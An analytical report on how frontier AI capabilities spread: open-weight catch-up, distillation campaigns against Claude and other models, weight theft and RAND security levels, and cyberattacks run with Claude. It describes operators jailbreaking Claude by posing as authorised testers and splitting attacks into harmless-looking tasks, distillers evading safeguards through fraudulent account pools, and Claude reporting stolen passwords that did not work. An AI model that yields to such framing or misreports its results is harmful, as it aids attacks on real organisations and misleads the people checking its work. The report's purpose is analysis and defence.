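Secrecy also cannot hide the fact that something works. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory succeeds, others know that the effort is worthwhile. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies built their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have needed only a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2 within seven months, well before a full open equivalent existed.

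This kind of catching up may be getting faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning with a closed model that did something new, and find that the time open-weight models take to match that model has halved with each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the era of AI agents. However, three eras is a small sample, and the result depends on which models and benchmarks the researchers chose.

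Copying has limits too. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving its models in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which suggests they have to discover a lot for themselves. Ho doubts that copying research makes up for having a tenth of the leader's compute, and thinks training on a stronger model's answers helps more.

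### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

A rival with a similar budget may not need to copy anything. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, Axios reported. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched it, completing AISI's 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview.

OpenAI is very unlikely to have built this capability in response to the announcement, because training takes months and only around 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. It is much more likely that two companies with comparable money and methods were heading for the same result, in which case restricting Mythos Preview could not have prevented it. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of its model and gave a less restricted version only to vetted defenders, so a second company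 had the capability but it was not yet freely available.

Anthropic's lead was probably somewhat bigger than the first result suggested. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in the same update. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower. The size of the lead is uncertain with so few attempts, but the forecast of at least six months was clearly wrong.

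### Who can train near the frontier

American companies have built every model at the top of Epoch AI's general index since 2023. In September 2026, the three highest-scoring models in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google also has the compute and research record to compete with them. Compute alone doesn't guarantee a place at the top, and Ho suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size.

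China is the only other country with several companies close behind the leaders, among them Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. The average gap is shorter than one would expect from the companies' budgets. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If a rival has a tenth of the leader's training budget, and performance per dollar improves fourteenfold a year (tenfold from Ho's estimate and 1.4-fold from chips), it needs ln 10 / ln 14 ≈ 0.87 years, or ten and a half months, to reach the leader's present level. The Chinese companies may be catching up faster than this because they also raise their budgets, because the gap in spending on training runs is narrower than the gap in total spending, or because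 they learn from the leaders' models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited the release as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But Kimi K3 was well behind in hacking, so its release did not contradict Amodei's estimate.

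The gap could widen again. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026), and American export controls limit the Chinese firms' supply of chips. Leading American developers can also run more copies of better models to speed up their research. Ho thought in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but was less sure about the longer run.

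Elsewhere, companies such as Mistral in France train their own models with much less compute. Most other countries and firms can only run or adapt models trained by others. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips to train but only a few to run. Two dozen countries have some hardware suited to training, but having some is far from having 10,000 chips free for one project.

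Adapting a model usually means training an open-weight model further on a particular task, which costs far less than building one from scratch. Running a model can cost even less. Epoch AI found that in August 2025 a gaming chip could already run models six to 12 months behind the frontier. The chip's owner could not have trained any of those models, and could run one only after the company that trained it published the weights.

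## How a model is copied through its answers

A rival without access to a model's weights can still copy some of its capabilities through distillation, which means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation spreads capabilities to new actors when the teacher belongs to someone else.

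Copying a model through its answers can start with very little data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used a cheaper OpenAI model to translate them, and ended up with 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on these examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can reuse a good answer from one expensive query without querying the original model again.

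The teacher can also grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude to grade answers against a rubric. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts, so it isn't limited to imitating the teacher's solutions.

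The teacher's most valuable output is often its reasoning, which it writes out before it answers. The reasoning shows the student a method that may work on other problems, rather than just the solution to one. Developers therefore often hide the reasoning or show only a summary, and many of the campaigns described below were attempts to obtain it.

### What the student learns

Coding, logical reasoning and the use of software tools seem to transfer well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company's experiments produced significant gains in these areas from fewer exchanges than Chinese developers had collected. It gives no figures, so the size of the gains is unknown.

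Distillation is a good way to catch up with leading developers, but it probably won't put a developer ahead of them. The student model does not gain every ability of the leading model, and it learns only from the questions that somebody thought to ask. Its developer also still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

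Safeguards are easily lost when a model is copied through its answers. Some are separate programs that check requests and block dangerous ones, and a student cannot learn these from the teacher's answers. A student could learn to imitate refusals, since the teacher writes them itself, but someone collecting answers about coding will get few refusals and has good reason to discard them. The student then acquires the skill without the refusals, unless its developer trains it to refuse.

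Moonshot's models fit this pattern. The Decoder notes that Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without objecting, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks in AISI's December tests. This is weak evidence about distillation, though, since Moonshot could have trained either model to refuse regardless of where its training data came from.

### The campaigns

In a memo quoted by TechInformed, OpenAI told a congressional committee on 12 February 2026 that it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The daily averages below assume that the campaigns listed as May to July lasted all three months.

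| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
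| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | No total | – | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but Anthropic may have become better at detecting campaigns, so the real growth could be smaller than it looks. The counts are also a poor measure of how much anyone learned. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, nearly 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

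Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers mostly went through resellers that run large pools of accounts under false identities. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors instead. Anthropic also says MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company.

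Anthropic attributed the campaigns using technical records, such as request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check those records. Anthropic also competes with all of these companies and campaigns for limits on chip sales to China. In February it argued that the companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and so did not show that chip controls had failed. That conclusion suits Anthropic commercially, which is a reason to be more cautious about its claims on the effect of distillation than about its claim that the campaigns happened.

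### What the American agencies and Reuters added

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the intelligence agency NSA published an advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of U.S. AI models. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes their central claim, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

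The advisory supports Anthropic's account but isn't fully independent of it. For example, the agencies repeat Anthropic's observation that MiniMax redirected traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. They also say the campaigns likely had the Chinese government's "awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offer no direct evidence that the state directed them.

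Some details are hard to reconcile. SecureWorld reports that the agencies link DeepSeek's campaign to its models V3 and R1. But many of the teacher models they list, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so DeepSeek could only have used those to train later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but the only distillation case Anthropic mentions involving its Fable or Mythos models is an attempt on Fable by Z.ai. The agencies may have had evidence from other sources.

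For its November investigation, Reuters drew on evidence from outside the accusers, reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. Researchers at the food-delivery company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate AI agents. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers were doing the same with OpenAI and Anthropic models.

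These documents are good evidence that distilling American models is common in China and that researchers do it openly. But the published projects that Reuters describes in detail are small, so they cannot confirm that anyone collected 151 million exchanges or show how much a flagship model improved as a result.

### How much of the rivals' progress it explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and each side had an obvious reason to favor its own explanation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese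 developers come close with far less compute.

The earlier estimate from budgets implies that a rival with a tenth of the leader's training budget should trail by about ten and a half months, but Chinese models have trailed by seven on average. Distillation could explain the difference of three and a half months, though growing budgets could account for some of it. The estimate is too crude to settle the dispute, partly because the rate of progress it assumes may already include some copying.

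Kimi K3 failed to build a single complete exploit on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters kept answers about hacking out of Kimi K3's training data. If so, models distilled from well-guarded teacher models should be worse at hacking than at other tasks.

GLM-5.2 does not fit that prediction well. Its developer, Z.ai, has also been accused of distillation, yet CAISI found the model closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Anthropic's experiments are another reason to doubt the prediction. In them, distillation could help a student towards dangerous hacking or biological abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, presumably because general reasoning carries over.

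Kimi K3.1 Pro further weakens The Decoder's explanation. Three months after K3, it matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges, although Moonshot said it had removed hacking data from the model. K3.1 Pro is unlikely to have learned these skills from Mythos 5, because Mythos 5 is not open to the public and Anthropic has not seen anyone try to distil it. Moonshot may have improved the model through its own work or by distilling general skills from other models.

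The tests covered different skills, though. K3 failed at browser exploits but had already completed one long network attack in July, so K3.1 Pro could have become much better at long network attacks while remaining poor at browser exploits. Running K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench would be a fairer test of whether that weakness has gone.

Z.ai is the clearest case of a developer trying to copy hacking skill. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it used public data on software flaws to write hacking exercises. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to collect solutions from Fable, but gave up because the safeguards made the results too poor. It then switched to another American company's leading model, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers, because its staff judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. GLM-5.3 can build exploits without human help. This doesn't prove that distillation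 gave it the ability, but strong safeguards on a single model did not stop Z.ai from producing a model that has it.

Distillation probably explains a substantial part of the Chinese developers' progress, especially in reasoning and coding, but the public evidence does not show that it is the main cause. Training the same model with and without the teacher's answers would provide better evidence, as would observing whether these developers fall behind when the teachers become harder to copy.

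### How developers detect and limit it

Tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set, even if each request, such as one for help with data analysis, looks innocent on its own. Developers look for such repetition, along with shared payment details, coordinated timing and new accounts that reach their usage limit immediately. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little, because resellers replace them. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, and can require users to prove their identity.

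Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude summarises its reasoning, and newer versions are harder to trick into revealing it in full. This protection is limited because a student model can also learn from the final answers, which must remain good enough for paying customers. Keeping a model away from the public protects it better, as the absence of known attempts to copy Mythos suggests, but the developer then gives up most of its customers.

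The American agencies recommend giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them, so that they don't realise they need another route to the model. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

Even a good detector could wrongly flag many honest customers. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and that a detector catches 90% of distillers but also flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so about 92% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. Because of this risk, developers look for patterns across many accounts before they act.

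There are early signs that the defences work. Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, two people told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One of them partly attributed the delay to better safeguards against distillation, and said that new American rules on computing power could push the release to early 2027 or later.

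This explanation comes from one anonymous person, and there are others. GLM-5.5 may have been delayed because very large models are hard to finish on time. It has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as GLM-5.4, the model Z.ai released that month in its place. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. If that is true, the delay matters less for proliferation than it might seem.

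When one developer protects its models, the copying can move to another developer's. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that safeguards had slowed the company's work. Moonshot reportedly began using Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. A developer that wants to protect its lead therefore depends on how well its competitors guard models of similar strength. Anthropic and the American agencies want companies to share information about suspicious accounts, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not specify who would organise this or what legal protection the companies would have.

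### The dispute between governments

In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser, argued that abilities built this way might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The delay to GLM-5.5 lends his prediction some support, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's results count against it. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The State Department then issued a worldwide warning that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

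American and Chinese officials discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. The Americans warned that some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting against genuine theft but made no concrete commitments.

The Chinese officials are right about the technique, as Anthropic and the American agencies both acknowledge. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing ones. The dispute is over breaking those terms on a huge scale, and over the false identities and stolen payment details that Anthropic says the resellers used.

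American developers' own record on intellectual property also weakens their moral complaint about distillation. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models, according to Fortune (2026). That record has no bearing, however, on whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities.

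Beijing has an economic reason not to discourage the practice. The government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in Chinese manufacturing, though they do not tell companies to copy American models.

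## How weights and research secrets are stolen, and how well they are guarded

A thief who steals a model's weights has the model itself, not the imitation that distillation produces. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how developers could protect their weights. It focused on weights because they are the product of everything a developer spends on compute, data and research.

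Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. For the price of that training run, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens with a stolen copy.

According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only hardware and the model's architecture to run it. Running a frontier model takes a few AI chips, rather than the tens of thousands that trained it. The architecture is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. Many engineers know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. Someone with only a few chips can run only a few copies at once, so theft helps a criminal who wants one good exploit more than a state that wants thousands of agents working together.

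Someone who steals a model's weights also avoids the safeguards that run outside the model. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public and restricts access to Mythos 5, but the two have the same weights and differ only in that Fable 5 has more filters around it. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 as well.

A developer cannot undo the theft of its weights. It still has its own copy, so it may not notice, and it cannot switch off the thief's copy the way it could close a customer's account. Catching the thief doesn't help if other copies exist.

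### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale runs from SL1 to SL5. Protection at each level should usually stop a particular class of attacker, and RAND gives a rough size for the largest operation in each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
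| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

These sums are small compared with what a frontier developer spends. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter is about a thousand times the budget of an SL4 operation. For a state that wants a frontier model, even a billion-dollar theft would be cheaper than matching that spending for long.

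In 2024, RAND recommended security measures that frontier developers had not yet fully adopted. Most could be achieved within about a year. They included keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people access them, watching for disloyal insiders, and hiring outside testers who imitate realistic attackers. RAND also recommended a harder measure, confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights even while the model is running.

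Large weights take longer to steal, which helps defenders. A model with 3 trillion weights, like Z.ai's GLM-5.5, fills three terabytes at one byte per weight. Copying it would take under seven hours at one gigabit per second, but about 28 days at ten megabits per second. The slower connection could still carry roughly 300,000 tokens of answers a second. A limit on outgoing data can therefore give defenders weeks to notice a theft without disrupting service to customers, but it has to cover every route out of the systems that hold the weights.

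### Research ideas

A limit on outgoing data does not protect an idea that fits in a sentence. A developer can keep its weights locked in a few places, but its ideas are in code, documents, chat messages and its employees' memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to these ideas, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build.

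A rival whose methods were two years out of date could cut its compute needs to about a ninth by stealing the current ones, even at the older estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of three each year.

The researchers identified 44 ways in which ideas can leak. The experts they consulted thought that routes that depend on people, such as spies, careless conversations and conference talks, were highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. So better computer security alone won't keep ideas secret.

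Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means that each person and each system holds only part of the knowledge. They define five levels of protection, matched to the same five classes of attacker:

- **Levels 1 and 2** are ordinary good practice, which many frontier developers may already follow.
- **Level 3** adds formal classification of documents, programmes to detect disloyal insiders, divided networks and checks on suppliers.
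- **Levels 4 and 5** involve isolated buildings shielded against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Developers may need a government's help with some of this.

A developer might reasonably guard its weights at a higher level than its ideas. Whether the weights or the ideas matter more depends on the thief. A criminal gang that cannot afford to train a model gains little from a better training method. A state with large data centres could gain more from the method than from any one model, because it could use the method in every model it trains afterwards. Guarding the weights also helps protect the ideas, because stolen weights can reveal some of the ideas behind them.

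Some stolen discoveries are dangerous even in the hands of people who cannot train a model. On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. An adversary who stole those discoveries might be able to start reading it.

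### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, a level roughly sufficient to stop criminals but not skilled hackers working for a state. Its sources were two people familiar with the results and Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security. Rosen said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

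Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story. Outside reviewers can miss both protections and flaws, so it is uncertain whether either company is at SL3 or slightly below it.

Anthropic itself says it is vulnerable to states, so that conclusion doesn't depend on those reviews. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own assessment, explains that Anthropic designed its current protections against criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's SL3 but covers similar attackers. The standard explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use previously unknown flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. The public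 evidence that OpenAI is vulnerable is weaker, consisting mainly of the reviews, Rosen's judgement and this remark by Anthropic, a competitor.

Anthropic's assessment lists ten controls, including approval by two people before anyone can access the weights, limits on outgoing data, and hourly identity checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. It redacts its caveats on six of them and doesn't identify which six, so outsiders can't tell how strong the controls are.

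Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies, and attackers are improving faster than defences. Its success against distillation adds to the risk, because a rival that can no longer copy a model by training on its answers has more reason to steal the weights.

Better AI also helps small teams attack. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*), so this was not a criminal attack. A break-in somewhere in a company also doesn't mean that the intruders can reach its weights. But if three people with a good model can do what used to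 take a larger team, RAND's 2024 figures overstate what an attack of a given strength now costs, and a company that reached SL3 two years ago would have to keep improving to stay there.

AI companies are responding to espionage partly by hiring from intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA.

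### The Mythos Preview incident

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the restricted Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had used the model regularly, but not for hacking, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

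In August, Anthropic described what is probably the same incident. A few contractors at companies that label training data had obtained an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) adds that they could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and shut off the access within 90 minutes.

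The contractors used the model but did not take its weights. Anthropic could therefore end their access and check its records of what they had asked, which would have been impossible if they had stolen the weights. The incident still shows that restricting a model to selected organisations can fail on the first day if a supplier is careless. Unauthorised users can also collect the model's answers to train another model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment, thezvi (2026) says this would be the biggest worry.

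No theft of a closed frontier model's weights is publicly known. The closest cases are leaks. RAND counts one definite leak of a leading model, Meta's LLaMA, and one arguable case, a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

This record is only mildly reassuring. A thief who published a frontier model's weights would attract attention at once, so that has probably not happened. But a state that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never find out.

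### What better protection costs

Rosen says stronger security would require companies to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. All of these measures slow research. Engineers improve a model by running many experiments, and they work more slowly if they need permission for each one or can't discuss results with colleagues.

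The highest level of security also conflicts with selling the model. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states. That would require completely isolated networks for training and research, and new hardware that lets people use the weights but not copy them. RAND thought this might take about five years to develop and install.

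Five years is far longer than any lead measured so far, so a developer that starts building SL5 protection only when it has a dangerous model will finish years too late. However, securing a model matters most until other developers match that model, so protection that delays a thief by six months may preserve most of the lead, even if it would eventually fail.

Unreleased models also need protection. Anthropic has no plans to release its "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but uses it heavily for its own work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anyone who stole it would have a capability that no public lag estimate includes. A developer could hold only its strongest model at SL4 and leave the rest at SL3, but the strongest model is the one its researchers most want to use.

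Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should be required to do more. They may not do enough on their own, partly because a company that accepts slower research may fall behind rivals that don't.

### A thief needs only the weakest developer

Suppose five developers hold models of similar ability, and a serious attempt to steal the weights has a 2% chance of success at the best-guarded developer, 10% at each of the next three, and 40% at the worst-guarded. An accident could happen at any of them, but a thief who knows these odds will start with the worst-guarded.

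| Situation | Thief attacks only the weakest | Thief attacks all five in turn |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 40% | 57% |
| The best-guarded developer becomes perfectly secure | 40% | 56% |
| The weakest developer improves to 10% | 10% | 36% |

The second column assumes that the attempts are independent and that an early failure does not alert the other developers. Making the best-guarded developer's security perfect makes almost no difference in either case. Once the weakest has improved to 10%, four developers are equally easy targets, and improving only one of them would not help against a thief who makes a single attempt. As with safety methods, a careful developer may do more good by sharing its security methods with competitors than by further improving its own security.

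This changes if one developer is well ahead. A thief who wants a capability that only the leader has must attack the leader, so the outcome depends on the leader's own security. But the leader may keep copies of its weights in several data centres run by different companies, and the thief needs to break into only the least secure one.

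## Judging what hackers and hostile states can do with it

An actor who gets hold of a powerful model can do more harm only if they can run it, gain an ability from it that they lacked, and cause harm that would not have happened otherwise. A gang may be unable to afford the chips for the largest open-weight models, and an expert hacker may gain little from a weak model.

The last condition is the hardest to check. Suppose a gang robbed 100 companies last year and, with AI, robs 130 this year. AI accounts for at most about 30 of those robberies, unless the gang would otherwise have robbed fewer companies than last year. If the gang was growing anyway, AI accounts for fewer than 30. Public reports usually give a total like the 130.

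### Attacks using closed models

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that its closed model, Claude, did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and breaking in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

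The operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm doing authorised tests, and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

Anthropic could see the requests, so AI's role is well established, though outsiders cannot check the 80–90% figure. How much harm the AI added is much less certain. The group mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools, and a well-funded state group could probably have attacked 30 organisations with human staff.

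By September 2026, Anthropic had found similar methods among criminals and lone activists. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist used Claude to develop a previously undocumented attack on WordPress websites, took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a search engine for looking up members of the targeted movement by name. The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen access keys, so other people paid for the AI.

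Other cases show how fast such attacks can be. Someone linked to the ShinyHunters extortion gang went from one stolen developer key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. In a month, one of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix.

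All of these attackers used closed Claude models, but not Anthropic's strongest. Since the open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly matches Claude Opus 4.5 at long network attacks, attackers could probably already run some of these campaigns with a model that nobody can switch off.

These cases support only limited conclusions. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. None of the attacks relied on an entirely new technique. People still chose the targets, and in several of the most serious break-ins they directed every step.

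An earlier study covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now differed from the rest in orchestration, the ability to organise AI agents and tools into a working attack, rather than in technical skill.

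### What states gain that criminals do not

Anthropic argues that state and criminal hackers now have much the same abilities and differ mainly in what they want. That may be true during a break-in, but states can do more with a model beforehand and afterward.

A state can connect a model to weapons such as rockets, which extortion gangs rarely have. One China-based user, whom Anthropic linked to military research institutions, used Claude to build software for finding and jamming an enemy's radars. Partway through, the user changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired it. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why.

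States can also compel companies to hand over data. A consultant who was probably working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. The system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant.

States can also be more patient than criminals. A spy agency may keep a zero-day secret for years, while criminals need to make money from it before someone fixes it. Criminals also often attack many victims at once, which makes discovery more likely. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) describes a planned attack of this kind that Google helped to prevent. Google inferred AI's role from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score. It doesn't know which model the criminals used,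 but doubts it was Google's own Gemini.

The leading states may still gain less from AI, relative to what they could already do, than a lone activist does, because their operations were already large before AI agents could run them. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's government networks faced 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day in 2024. It also describes a contractor for Chinese intelligence that began scanning foreign targets on an industrial scale in 2018, using software built by people.

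### Attacks using open-weight models

Most of the detailed evidence concerns closed models because their developers can watch how people use them. Z.ai cannot see what people do with its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers. A lack of reports about open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that criminals aren't using them.

The best public evidence of such use comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm. Lee reports that the firm saw Chinese state-linked groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware. The timing suggests that the models helped, but the groups might have attacked more anyway, and the number of successful attacks may not have risen.

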